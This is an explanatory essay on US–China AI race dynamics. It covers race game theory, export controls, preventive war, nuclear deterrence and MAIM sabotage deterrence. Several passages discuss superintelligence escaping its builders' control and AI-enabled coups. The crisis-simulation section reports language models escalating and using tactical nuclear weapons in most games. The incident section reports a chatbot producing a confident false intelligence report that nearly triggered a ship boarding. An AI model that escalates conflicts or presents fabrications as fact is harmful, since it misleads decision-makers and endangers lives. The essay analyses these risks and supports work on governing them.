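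A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. If e is 0, the team doesn't care who wins, and if e is 1, it thinks a rival's success would be as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams have an enmity of 1 and a µ of 1, and neither knows its own capability or the other's. If both choose full safety, each has a 50% chance of success and there is no risk of disaster. If one cuts its safety to 90%, its chance of finishing first rises to 59.5%, and its chance of success rises to 59.5% × 90%, or about 54%. Starting from full safety, each team therefore has a reason to cut it.

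The cuts stop when both teams reach 50% safety and each has a 25% chance of success. If one team cut safety to 40%, it would finish first more often, but its chance of success would fall to 23.8%. If it went back up to 60%, its chance would be 24.3%. Neither team can do better by changing its safety level alone, which game theorists call a Nash equilibrium. The chance of disaster is now 50%, and racing has halved each team's chance of success.

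The same reasoning gives a general formula for n teams. If a team cuts its safety by a small amount, its chance of winning rises by that amount divided by µ. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e to the team, where s is the safety level that everyone has chosen. Against this, the team would have won anyway with a probability of 1/n, and its AI is now a little more dangerous. The gain equals the loss when

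s × e / µ = 1/n, so s = µ / (e × n)

If the formula gives more than 1, the teams choose full safety. With two teams, halving enmity from 1 to 0.5 raises safety from 50% to 100%. With five teams and an enmity of 1, safety falls to 20%, so the risk of disaster is 80%.

The result changes if the teams know everyone's capability. If the leader is ahead by 0.3 and enmity is 1, it can choose at most 30% safety without risking being overtaken. If it chose 50%, its rival could win with a safety level just below 20%, and would prefer a roughly 20% chance of success to none. In general, the leader's safety level is its lead divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1 (100%). A close race is therefore very dangerous when both sides know it is close.

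The table gives the risk of disaster when µ is 1, from the formulas that Armstrong and colleagues derived.

| Teams and enmity | Nobody's capability known | Each team knows its own | Everyone's known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Five teams, enmity 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

The risk is much lower if capability matters more than taking chances. With µ at 4, two bitter rivals face no risk if neither knows any team's capability, 8% if each knows only its own, and 23% if each knows both. Extra teams can even reduce the risk when µ is 10 and each team knows only its own capability. Going from two bitter rivals to five then cuts the risk from 1.3% to 0.5%, because the winner is more likely to be a strong team that saw no need to take risks.

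The teams in this model cannot negotiate or inspect each other, and Armstrong and colleagues note that secrecy can destroy the trust needed for an agreement. The results therefore don't justify great powers hiding their progress. The model also assumes that a team that takes every precaution faces no danger. Nobody knows how to build superintelligence that safely, so the results showing zero risk are too optimistic.

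### Can states escape the race?

Later models disagree about whether states could agree to stop racing. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) treats the AI arms race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, although both would prefer that neither defected. In its model, a state's security equals its own AI capability minus some multiple of its rival's. A state that pauses therefore becomes less secure if its rival continues, so both reduce safety work to the minimum. This result largely follows from how the model measures security, which leaves out the possibility of a catastrophe that destroys both states.

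Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, include that cost. In their model, each of two states either pauses or races with a 15% risk of catastrophe. They find four possible situations:

- Both states pause because they fear catastrophe more than they want to win.
- Both race because each fears the other's victory more than catastrophe.
- Each would pause if it trusted the other to pause, but would otherwise race.
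- The leader pauses, and the state behind it races to overtake.

Whether a state gains by racing depends on how bad a catastrophe would be. As a simplified example, suppose two states are level, and that winning safely is worth 1, losing is worth 0 and a catastrophe is worth −C. If both pause, each has an even chance of winning, which is worth 0.5. A state that races while the other pauses is sure to finish first but has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe, so racing is worth 0.85 − 0.15C. This is better than pausing only if C is below about 2.3.

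If C is higher, neither state wants to break a mutual pause. But a state that expects its rival to race will still race, because pausing alone would give up its chance of winning and leave it facing the catastrophe anyway. Agreement is easier when the gap between winning and losing is smaller. If losing were worth 0.3, for example, both states would prefer to keep a mutual pause once C was above about 1.3.

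Most people would say that human extinction is more than 2.3 times as bad as winning is good. The 15% risk estimate, which Roussel and colleagues base on surveys of AI researchers, is the harder problem. A leader who thought the risk was only 2% would break the pause unless they considered extinction more than 24 times as bad as winning is good. The model therefore supports a pause only if leaders believe the warnings. Roussel and colleagues argue that people increasingly believe them, citing open letters by scientists and a poll in which 64% of Americans opposed developing superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe and controllable. Neither is strong evidence of what the American and Chinese leaders believe.

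In their model, states are also most likely to race when they are nearly level. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) assumes such a contest, between two identical players who learn about safety at the same rate. The chance that AI is safe rises with time, but more slowly as the years pass. If one year of waiting gave an 18% chance, five years would give 63% and ten years 86%. Most of the benefit would come from the first few years of waiting, which are the years lost in a close race.

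### The Manhattan Trap

In 2024 a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to develop human-level AI. Katzke and Futerman argue that racing to superintelligence in this way defeats its own purpose. They reason from the assumptions of those who want to race, without trying to prove that superintelligence is near or hard to control.

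The case for racing rests on two assumptions. The first is that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a military advantage decisive enough to overcome even a rival's nuclear deterrent. Such an advantage would require a sudden leap in capability, since rivals could keep up with gradual progress or disrupt it. The second is that states are rational, care most about their own survival and understand what superintelligence could do, since a state that did not understand the danger would not be racing.

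If both are true, Katzke and Futerman argue, a state would have to survive three dangers to win. First, a frightened rival might attack before the project was finished. Second, the state might lose control of the system. A system able to defeat every army in the world could also defeat its builder's, and a sudden leap in capability would leave very little time to work out how to control it. Third, whoever controlled the system would have as great an advantage over their own country as over foreign ones. That would make a coup much easier, so a project to protect democracy from China might end democracy in the United States.

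Security measures cannot remove the problem. If Chinese spies can steal the results, the United States loses much of its lead, but if they can't, China has more reason to attack. Key information from the original Manhattan Project leaked to the Soviet Union despite great efforts to protect it.

Katzke and Futerman conclude that states face a trust dilemma, in which each would rather cooperate than race as long as it expects the other to cooperate. In their illustration, both get 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. Suppose a state thinks the other will hold back with probability p. Holding back is then worth 10p, and racing is worth 2p + (1 − p). Holding back is better when

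10p > p + 1, so p > 1/9

A state should therefore hold back if it thinks its rival is more than 11% likely to do the same. This is why Katzke and Futerman think inspections could work even if they were far from perfect.

But the 11% depends on the assumed payoffs. If winning the race alone were worth 9 instead of 2, a state would need to be more than 50% sure that its rival would cooperate. If being left behind were also worth −10 instead of 0, it would need to be about 92% sure. Someone who expects the winner to control superintelligence and the loser to live under foreign rule will choose numbers like these and want very good inspections before agreeing to anything.

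Katzke and Futerman give an example of such a choice. Suppose the United States thinks that a superintelligence it built would have a 10% chance of escaping control, and that China has a 20% chance of building one if the United States holds back. If the United States considers a Chinese victory as bad as losing control, it will go ahead. They answer that an agreement could reduce the 20%, but this works only if the United States can tell whether China is complying.

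They were optimistic about this because they expected a superintelligence project to be easy to tell apart from ordinary commercial AI. It would need enormous data centres, and nobody would depend on its product yet. That expectation looks less convincing now. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, reports that since about the summer, AI has been speeding up development of the next generation of AI at Anthropic, which Amodei runs, and elsewhere in the industry. If companies that sell AI to the public could reach superintelligence by improving their ordinary models, inspectors would have to examine the data centres and research teams that serve customers. That would bring back the conflict between transparency and security that makes arms control rare.

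The argument is strongest against deliberately rushing to gain military supremacy, and weaker as a case for a state giving up a lead it already has.

### The case for keeping a lead

A state that is well ahead can slow down without losing the race. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, a leader with an enmity of 1 can choose 30% safety if it is ahead by 0.3 and 60% if it is ahead by 0.6. On this view, restricting a rival's access to computer chips need not make a race worse, because it gives the leader time to work on safety. In an interview with ChinaTalk, Amodei said that his concern about racing and his support for export controls "aren't really opposed", and that he was particularly worried about the United States and China being equally matched.

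The other reason to stay ahead is fear of what a rival would do with superintelligence. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) begins its argument against stopping with the danger that authoritarian states would build advanced AI first. If there is a serious chance that such a state would use it to make its rule permanent, its rivals could reasonably accept some risk of accidents to prevent that.

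It is less clear how much time the lead provides. StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, quotes Amodei's estimate that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Amodei had written in September that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. Even if every American company slowed down together, they would probably gain at most the lower of those figures, one year, unless China also slowed down or fell further behind. American companies are also rarely more than a few months ahead of each other, so any company that used the national lead to slow down alone would risk its own position.

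Efforts to extend a lead can also make the rivalry more hostile. Suppose a leader is ahead by 0.3 and enmity is 0.5, which allows 60% safety. If export controls increased the lead to 0.4 but raised enmity to 0.8, the leader could maintain only 50% safety. Nobody has measured the lead or the enmity well enough to say which effect is larger. China's reaction to Amodei's September essay suggests that enmity matters. The essay combined a call to slow down with a call for tighter controls, and China's commerce ministry dismissed the plan as a Cold War script (Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*).

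A country's lead in AI may also prevent an agreement that would make the lead unnecessary. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that China will not accept limits that leave it permanently in second place. Amodei wants the United States to pursue coordination with China while keeping its export controls. China might accept a deal on those terms if the alternative were to fall even further behind, but it would have an obvious reason to cheat.

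Rivals can also end up racing because each thinks it is the more careful one. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post suggests that a company might give itself an 80% chance of handling AI well and its competitors only 60%, which would make it reluctant to stop alone. But two rivals could both believe this, and at least one of them would be wrong. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* discusses a similar problem under the name "Saviour's Trap". This can happen between countries too, since most governments trust themselves more than their rivals.

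Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but thinks Amodei asserts the danger of a Chinese lead more than he demonstrates it. A slightly better model does not obviously bring military domination, which also depends on factories, energy, allies and trained people. Bauschard also questions the assumption that the United States would still control AI powerful enough to outweigh all of those. Katzke and Futerman make a similar argument. A modest lead is useful and fairly safe to hold, while an overwhelming one would matter more but also frighten rivals more and be harder to control.

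### Are the United States and China racing?

American officials talk about an AI race. In July 2025 the White House published an AI plan called "Winning the Race". Anthropic welcomed the plan and also asked for strict export controls. The United States had been restricting sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022. Clark (2025), testifying to Congress for Anthropic, said these controls had already limited China's ability to produce more advanced chips of its own.

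But American policy has not been consistent. In January 2026 the government was easing its ban so that Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, could sell its powerful H200 processors to China. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic CEO Says Selling Advanced AI Chips to China Is ‘Crazy’* (2026) reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's CEO, compared this to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. The government was to receive 25% of the proceeds, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic boss Dario Amodei slams Trump over ‘crazy’ decision* (2026). This arrangement suggests that the government did not believe these chips would decide who dominated the world.

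Policy then tightened again. Chinese companies had been able to rent computing power from data centres abroad without importing any chips. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires licences for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explained that month. The rule fits the idea of a race better than the January decision did, but it could also be meant to protect a general technological advantage. Katzke and Futerman described that aim in 2024 as the dominant one in American politics and distinguished it from a race to superintelligence.

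Chinese policy is similarly mixed. In 2017 the government set out to make China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. But its "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 mostly aims to spread AI through industry, public services and daily life, with a target of more than 70% of people and firms using new AI devices and agents by 2027. A country can pursue that goal without building the most capable model. Chinese companies are more ambitious. Roussel and colleagues mention that Eddie Wu, the head of the technology company Alibaba, announced a plan to reach superintelligence, with investments of over $53 billion.

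Both governments want to lead in AI, but their published policies fit a broad economic and military competition better than an all-out effort to build superintelligence first. Secret programmes could change this assessment. Either government might also start such an effort because it believed the other already had, as the Soviet bioweapons programme shows.

### What the companies say, and what drives them

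The leading American companies cite the rivalry with China as a reason to continue developing AI, even when they ask for limits. On 30 November 2026 Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment (how well the model follows its builders' intentions). Six weeks is between an eighth and a quarter of the lead over China that he described. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, summarises his answer to the objection that China would catch up: the United States has other ways to hold China back and is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions. Amodei also supports three bills on chip controls. Anthropic has argued separately that democracies should build a commanding lead by 2028, partly by stopping Chinese companies from training their models on the output of American ones.

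On the same day, OpenAI made its own proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*, which supports limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. It also calls continued progress imperative and says that countries have a growing stake in developing the most capable systems. Yet OpenAI had been asking for a slowdown for months. *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race* (Curi, Mills and Fried, 2026) quotes the view that racing ahead at all costs "seems absurd" to anyone who has grasped how serious the stakes are.

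These statements are weak evidence about what China is doing. A company that wants to keep building AI has a reason to stress the foreign threat, and limits on Chinese competitors would also help its business. The companies may still be sincere, since both have asked for rules that would slow them down.

Some critics think competition for money matters more than competition between states. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, describes a handful of companies racing for market share and investment, and points out that Anthropic, which wants everyone to slow down, was winning and preparing to go public. Amodei agrees that commercial incentives can cause a race to the bottom. He hopes to counter this with a "race to the top", in which a successful company's safety practices attract staff and customers, so other companies copy them. He also admits that being ahead speeds up the whole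 field. Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic's example encourages others to race to superintelligence too, and that a company could raise standards from second place.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) estimates how much commercial rivalry could speed up AI development. It models three companies as they move from the first AI that can automate machine-learning engineering to one that surpasses human scientists in every field. In the model, this takes 18 months if the companies race, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. If a common rule set the same research effort for all three, it would take 69 months and the risk would fall to about 4%.

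In the model, companies race because each wants to win the commercial prize and counts only its own share of the danger its speed creates. If the danger at full speed is 75%, removing the contest for the prize first closes over 90% of the gap in risk between racing and the common rule. If the danger is 25%, it closes 69%. These figures depend on which of the two causes is removed first. Averaged over both orders, the contest accounts for 65% of the gap when the danger is 75% and 44% when it is 25%.

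Gan acknowledges that these results are illustrative. The 18 months and the 75% come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan set the strength of the contest so that racing companies would spend half their computing power on research. The results show that commercial competition could produce very fast racing without any foreign rival, but they do not measure how much of today's speed is due to that competition.

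Gan also concludes that if every company published its findings at once, all of them would slow to the pace of the common rule. This seems to contradict Armstrong and colleagues, but their result is about teams knowing how close their rivals are, which gives them a reason to hurry, while Gan's is about sharing the technology itself, which prevents anyone from getting ahead. Countries would find such sharing much harder to accept, because published findings also reach foreign rivals, and a US government that fears China's military will not want to give China the best American research.

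In this model, voluntary restraint achieves less than a common rule because when one company slows down, the others slow down by less. In September 2026, six AI and chip companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to safety controls and audits. The accord doesn't limit speed, so Gan expects the race to continue as fast as before.

If companies are the main cause, the United States could slow much of the race through its own laws, without waiting for China. The 6 to 12 months that Amodei describes would be enough time to begin. After that, Chinese companies might catch up, which would make the rivalry between the two states matter much more. Governments could also take over the race from companies. The EA Forum's entry on AI races warns that a race between governments, unlike one between private firms, could make the world less stable and a great-power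 war more likely.

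## Could AI development start a great-power war?

A state that fears losing an AI race can try to go faster or to stop the leader by force. In a paper for Perry World House and RAND, the political scientist Karl Mueller writes that competition over AI would lead to war only if AI gave national leaders a stronger motive to use force and they then decided that force was worth the risk. Most discussion concentrates on the motive, but great powers have had plenty of motives for war since 1945 and have almost always decided against fighting one another.

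A state could start a war because it fears that AI will make a rival dominant or leave its own nuclear weapons open to attack. Leaders could also go to war by mistake because an AI system misled them.

### Attacking before a rival gets ahead

Nuclear weapons are the closest precedent. The United States had a nuclear monopoly from 1945 to 1949 and could have attacked the Soviet Union to preserve it, but did not. In 1963 and 1964 American officials considered destroying China's nuclear sites, but again the United States did not attack. Israel did bomb an Iraqi reactor in 1981, but Iraq was far less able to retaliate than a great power would be.

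Leaders would start a preventive war over AI only if they expected a shift in power that was large, visible in advance, close at hand and possible to stop by force. There are reasons to doubt each of these conditions.

Human-level AI, also called artificial general intelligence (AGI), would not automatically make a state dominant, according to *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), a report from the Washington think tank CNAS. The state would have to turn the technology into wealth, weapons or influence more cheaply than it could by other means, and it might fail. Fearon, who also wrote a paper for Perry World House and RAND, gives the example of a brilliant AI design for a drone swarm. Somebody would still have to build the factories, train the troops and settle thousands of small disputes about how to do both.

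Fearon adds that nuclear weapons have weakened the link between wealth and conquest. North Korea has a tiny economy, 7% of the population of the United States and 2% of China's, yet its nuclear forces make it quite secure against invasion by either. The United States still could not safely invade China even if AI made it much richer. AI might decide a fight over something less than national survival, such as Taiwan, where better targeting could help China disable American forces early on. But a shift in power large enough to threaten a great power's existence would probably also require a way to defeat its nuclear deterrent.

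Leaders act on what they expect, so a false belief about AI could be as dangerous as a true one. CNAS warns that human-level AI may not arrive at a single moment that outsiders can observe. A government that missed its rival's breakthrough would have no reason to attack, but one that was unsure of its rival's progress might assume the worst. Sarah Kreps, another contributor to the Perry World House and RAND collection, thinks a long period of such uncertainty is the main danger, and that a faster and more open race might be safer. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, replies in the same collection that speed leads developers to cut corners. Rivals in a hurry also have strong reasons to keep secrets, so a race that is both fast and open may not be possible.

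China may not see an American lead as a reason to fight. CNAS finds that human-level AI is becoming a higher priority for the Chinese government but does not guide AI researchers in China as it does those in Silicon Valley. Mueller suggests that China might let the United States develop the technology first and then try to make better use of it. In that case, China would gain more from spying on American laboratories than from destroying them.

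In Fearon's bargaining model, sudden shifts in power are harder to settle peacefully than gradual ones, so it matters how long rivals would have to respond to advances in AI. Mueller assumes that human-level AI would take more than a few years to spread through a major country's economy and armed forces. A rival could use those years to copy it or catch up. The main reason to doubt that a rival could do so is that AI already helps to develop better AI, which could turn a lead of months into a much larger one.

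Force also has to work. Mueller lists many possible targets, including laboratories, chip factories, data centres, power lines, researchers and the AI models themselves. It would be hard to protect them all, but damaging a rival's AI industry is easier than stopping it, since companies can copy a model to other sites and rebuild. A state gains by attacking only if

D × (p − q) > W

where D is the loss it expects if its rival becomes dominant, p is the chance of that without an attack, q is the chance with one, and W is the expected cost of the attack. Suppose D is 100, and an attack would cut the chance of dominance from 40% to 30%. The attack saves 10 on average. If it also carried a 15% chance of a nuclear war that the state considered equally bad, it would cost 15, so the state would be better off waiting. If the attack cut the chance to 10%, it would save 30 and look worthwhile. However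 frightening the rival's project is, an attack that barely delays it makes little sense.

As Mueller points out, a low chance of success deters an attacker only if it has something to lose by trying. A state may lose so little by attempting a cyberattack or bribing an employee that it would try even with a small chance of success. Sabotage is therefore much more likely than war, and it need not lead to war. Stuxnet, a computer virus widely attributed to the United States and Israel, wrecked Iranian centrifuges around 2010 without starting a war. However, China could retaliate far more strongly than Iran could.

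In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, RAND researchers Burdette and Demelash (2025) also judge the probability of a preventive war over AI to be low in absolute terms. They think a state is more likely to start one to preserve its monopoly on human-level AI than to stop a rival from gaining one. This makes sense because a state that already had such AI would know what the AI could do and might expect to win easily. But a state in that position can still choose not to attack, as the United States did when it alone had nuclear weapons.

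RAND finds that the risk is highest if leaders believe AI will bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they expect the changes to be rapid and the first state's advantage to last. The newsletter Import AI, which quotes this finding, describes a dilemma: telling leaders how powerful AI could become may make an attack more likely. The effect probably depends on what people tell them. Leaders who hear that the winner will dominate the world have a reason to attack if they expect to lose, but a warning that nobody may be able to control superintelligence gives every government a reason to hold back.

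Some Americans are considering preventive attacks as well as fearing them. A CNAS report by Jacob Stokes recommends that American officials rehearse how and when they might act to keep China from building human-level AI. Stokes wrote that if China were about to get there first, the options to consider should include military strikes on Chinese data centres. Chinese officials can read these recommendations and might see them as a sign that the United States intends to attack, even though planning for such a case doesn't imply that intention.

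### Could AI make nuclear forces vulnerable?

*Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI* (Goldstein and Salib, 2025) asks whether human-level AI will break the system of deterrence that helped prevent a war between the superpowers. AI could do this by helping one side find the other's missile submarines and mobile launchers, disable the systems that command them, or shoot down the missiles that survive.

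A disarming strike has to succeed almost completely. Suppose a country has 100 mobile missiles, and an attacker has a 99% chance of destroying each one. If the chances are independent, the probability of destroying all 100 is 0.99^100, or about 37%. If missile defences then stopped nine out of ten surviving missiles, the probability that none got through would rise to about 90%. In peacetime, few leaders would accept the remaining one in ten chance of losing at least one city, but a leader who expected the other side to strike within hours might.

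Fearon thinks AI is unlikely to give any state high confidence in such a strike. Thousands of sensors, missiles and people would have to work together as planned on the first attempt, because nobody can rehearse the whole operation against a real enemy. He cites Edward Geist, a RAND researcher, who argues that combining the sensors' data may be too hard for any computer once the defender uses decoys. Geist's conclusion may be too strong, because results about problems computers cannot solve usually concern the hardest cases, and a real country's defences may be easier to work out.

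Defenders can also keep bombers in the air, hide spare weapons or smuggle small ones into the attacker's country. If AI made submarines easy to find in the oceans, the United States, Russia and China could move their missile submarines into Lake Superior, Lake Baikal and Lake Qinghai, where enemy ships could not hunt them. Russia is already developing Poseidon, a long-range nuclear-powered torpedo, apparently in part because it worries about American missile defences. Several of these measures would create dangers of their own. Weapons hidden near an enemy's cities, for example, would be hard to guard and would terrify the country that discovered them.

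A cyberattack on command systems could be more dangerous than better tracking, because it might disable many weapons at once. The calculation for 100 missiles would then be misleading, since their chances of surviving would no longer be independent. Fearon proposes cutting these systems off from other networks as thoroughly as possible and protecting the remaining radio links with codes kept on paper. He also expects most such damage to be temporary, so the attacker would still need to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government before its enemy recovered.

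Fearon's case is convincing about what a well-prepared country could eventually do, but preparation takes time. A new class of submarine takes many years to design and build, while AI can improve substantially in months. He accepts that AI could weaken nuclear forces as they are now arranged, and that rushing to repair them would bring its own risks. Even then, he thinks a planned surprise attack is unlikely, and he worries more about a crisis in which each side fears the other is about to strike.

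That fear may already be affecting policy. Paul Scharre, who led the Pentagon team that wrote the first American policy on autonomous weapons, told Rodriguez in October 2025 that AI surveillance might in theory track mobile missiles and submarines. Even if this proves very difficult, the worry gives countries such as China a reason to build more nuclear weapons. A larger Chinese arsenal would be harder to destroy, which should make a first strike less tempting, but it would also make any nuclear war worse. A state might want the ability to strike first only as a bargaining tool, but its rival could never be sure the state wouldn't use it.

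### Speed and false alarms

In the same interview, Scharre compares future warfare to stock trading, where computer programs reacting to one another within milliseconds have caused sudden crashes. Armed forces that let machines respond to machines might similarly start a "flash war". Stock exchanges can suspend trading when prices move too fast, but no equivalent authority can halt fighting between enemies. Scharre expects fighting on this scale to be decades away. Most drones in Ukraine still have human pilots, and American officers generally want people to stay in control, but an army that is losing to a faster enemy may decide to give machines more control.

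Direct machine control of nuclear weapons is a less immediate worry. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* argues that AI will not start a nuclear war anytime soon. The United States and China have both said that people should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. There is less agreement on what else AI should be allowed to do. Jon Wolfsthal of the Federation of American Scientists, quoted in Futurism, knows of no standing Pentagon guidance on whether or how to use AI in nuclear command systems.

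A president who makes the final decision may still rely on information from AI. In the 1980s the Soviet Union built a computer system called VRYAN to estimate the chance of an American surprise attack from signs such as the amount of blood in American blood banks. Soviet intelligence officers got credit for sending in reports, so they filled the system with worthless ones. Modern AI could process such data much better, but bad inputs would still make its estimates unreliable. It would also have no real nuclear attacks to learn from, and nobody could test whether its estimates were accurate.

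Even a very accurate warning system would produce mostly false alarms, because real attacks are so rare. Suppose the chance of a surprise attack on any given day is one in a million, and a system detects 99% of attacks but raises a false alarm on one day in a thousand. It would give a false alarm about every three years, and any given alarm would have only about a one-in-a-thousand chance of being real.

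Scharre recommends checking each alarm with a separate system that uses different algorithms and data. If a second, equally accurate system made independent errors, the chance of a real attack when both gave an alarm would rise to about 50%. If both systems had learned from the same data and made the same mistakes, the second alarm would barely change that chance from what it was after the first.

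### The Chinese ship

In spring 2026, during the American war with Iran, a false report led US forces to prepare to intercept a Chinese ship in the Middle East. Lillis and Cohen revealed the incident in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (CNN, 18 September 2026), citing four people familiar with it.

According to CNN's account, summarised in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026), an analyst at Special Operations Command asked a chatbot about intelligence related to the ship's manifest. The chatbot combined public information with classified intercepts and identified the cargo as parts for a nuclear weapons programme. The analyst then used AI to turn this into a standard intelligence report, which circulated within the military. Two of CNN's sources said armed personnel were preparing to board the ship,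 and military aircraft were already airborne. Shortly before the operation, officials looked more closely at the evidence, found the chatbot's mistake and cancelled the mission.

CNN could not find out what the ship was really carrying. The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) adds that CNN did not say where the ship was going. The Pentagon and the special operations headquarters for the Pacific did not respond to CNN, so the story rests on anonymous sources, although several agree on the main points.

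CNN said that an operation against a Chinese vessel could have risked spiralling into armed conflict, but many headlines went further. Campbell (2026) treated war as the likely result in *AI almost led the US military to start a war with China*, and Biddle (2026) wrote in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War* that the incident "could have genuinely led to the extinction of the species". The extracts in Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026) show that the claim that the report "almost started a war" comes from a single source.

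Earlier mistakes suggest that war was unlikely. In 1993 American officials wrongly believed that a Chinese cargo ship, the *Yinhe*, was taking ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. The US Navy followed it for weeks, and an inspection in Saudi Arabia found none. In 1999 American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade after intelligence officers misidentified the building, killing three people. China was furious both times but did not fight. These cases make the phrase "almost started a war" hard to justify, but they don't show that the 2026 operation would have been safe, because China is much stronger now and a boarding party might have met armed resistance.

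Intelligence services have also made serious mistakes without AI. In this case, AI made the mistake harder to spot because the report looked like the work of a careful analyst. AI can also increase the number of mistakes. If analysts use it to write ten times as many reports and the share of false ones stays the same, officials will have ten times as many false reports to catch. CNN found that the American military has no single standard for checking information that AI produces. Meanwhile, the Pentagon's January 2026 strategy aims to create an "AI-first" force and turn intelligence into action faster.

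Enemies could exploit the same weakness. Admiral Frank Bradley, who leads Special Operations Command, has warned that simple AI tools are undermining leaders' confidence in digital information (Defense One, *AI-enabled deception threatens future operations, raises chances of large conflict*, 2026). A third country that wanted the United States and China to fight could plant false evidence for their AI systems to find.

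### Language models in simulated crises

Researchers have tested how AI would behave if leaders let it make or recommend decisions in a crisis. In 2024 Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues had language models run eight imaginary countries for 14 simulated days. In each simulation, one model played all eight countries, choosing from 27 actions that ranged from peace talks to nuclear attack. The team tested five models in three scenarios with different starting points: a calm world, an invasion and a cyberattack.

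All five models tended to escalate, often by building up their forces, and it was hard to predict when they would. Nuclear attacks were rare, and were most common with a version of GPT-4 that had not gone through the usual training to make it helpful and safe. The way companies train a model can therefore greatly affect how it behaves in such a game.

The first experiment did not show whether people would have done better. Max Lamparth and colleagues, some of whom had worked on that experiment, gave 214 national security experts a fictional crisis between the United States and China and asked language models to simulate the experts' teams. The models and the experts agreed on many choices, but the models could be more aggressive, and their answers changed with the details of the scenario. Telling a model that the players were pacifists or aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference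 to its choices, so it simulated those people poorly.

Kenneth Payne of King's College London published a more alarming result in February 2026. Three newer models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, played 21 games against one another as leaders of nuclear-armed states. At least one side used a tactical (battlefield) nuclear weapon in about 95% of the games, though full-scale nuclear attacks were much rarer. No model gave in or withdrew, and threats provoked the other side more often than they made it back down.

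These results are a good reason to keep language models away from such decisions, but they are weak evidence about the chance of a real war. The models may have treated the crisis as a game to win, since no one would die if they lost. The researchers also wrote the scenarios and the list of possible actions, and those choices can make violence seem expected. Payne had no human players for comparison, and companies have since released more capable models that may behave differently. The more realistic danger is that a frightened leader asks for advice and gets a confident recommendation to escalate.

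### When peace breaks down, and when people miss it

Owen Cotton-Barratt's *AI takeoff and nuclear war* distinguishes two ways in which rapid progress in AI could lead to war. The first is fundamental instability, where there is no longer a peaceful arrangement that suits everyone. In the second, such an arrangement exists, but leaders fail to reach it because they misunderstand a fast-changing situation or let national pride get in the way. Better advice would help only in the second case.

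The situation is fundamentally unstable when a state correctly expects its rival to become unbeatable next year and cannot trust any promise of restraint. Better intelligence might not help a state that is about to lose its independence, and could even confirm that attacking is its best chance. The Chinese ship is an example of the other danger, since neither government had any reason to want a fight, and better intelligence would have helped.

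Cotton-Barratt thinks it is probably easier to reduce the risk that leaders miss a peaceful outcome. But he also suggests commitments to share power over AI, as well as its benefits, so that no government sees war as its best option. The gains from AI could be large enough to divide in a way that everyone prefers to war. The harder part is making the leading state keep its promise once it no longer needs its rivals' consent.

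He also explains why uncertainty about AI is itself alarming. If AI is equally likely to raise the risk of nuclear war tenfold or cut it to a tenth, the expected risk is about five times the present one, because the increase adds far more risk than the decrease removes.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

In March 2025 the AI researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI, proposed using threats of sabotage to keep the peace. They named the idea Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) after mutual assured destruction, in which nuclear powers don't attack each other because each could destroy the other in return. Under MAIM, a state that tried to gain sole control of superintelligence would expect its rivals to disable the project.

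*On the Rationality of Deterring ASI*, a forum post about their strategy, argues that rivals have a reason to sabotage the leading state's AI project whether they expect that state to lose control of its AI or keep it, because losing control would endanger every country and keeping it would let the state threaten every other country's survival. Rivals could start with spies who spoil the training of a model, move on to cyberattacks against data centres or their power supply, and bomb the data centres as a last resort.

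Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang believe sabotage is easy enough that MAIM already describes the situation between the United States and China. Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* restates this as the claim that countries will forcibly prevent their rivals from racing to superintelligence. One reader of the forum post objected that it presented what its writers wanted as inevitable. The distinction matters because a threat doesn't deter a country that doubts its rival will carry it out.

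*Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, a RAND commentary (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025), describes MAIM as a counterpart to mutual assured destruction in which rivals respond with preventive sabotage. Under nuclear deterrence, states threaten to retaliate for an attack, which satellites and radar can usually detect within minutes. Under MAIM, they threaten to attack in response to research, which is much harder to see and may look like ordinary business.

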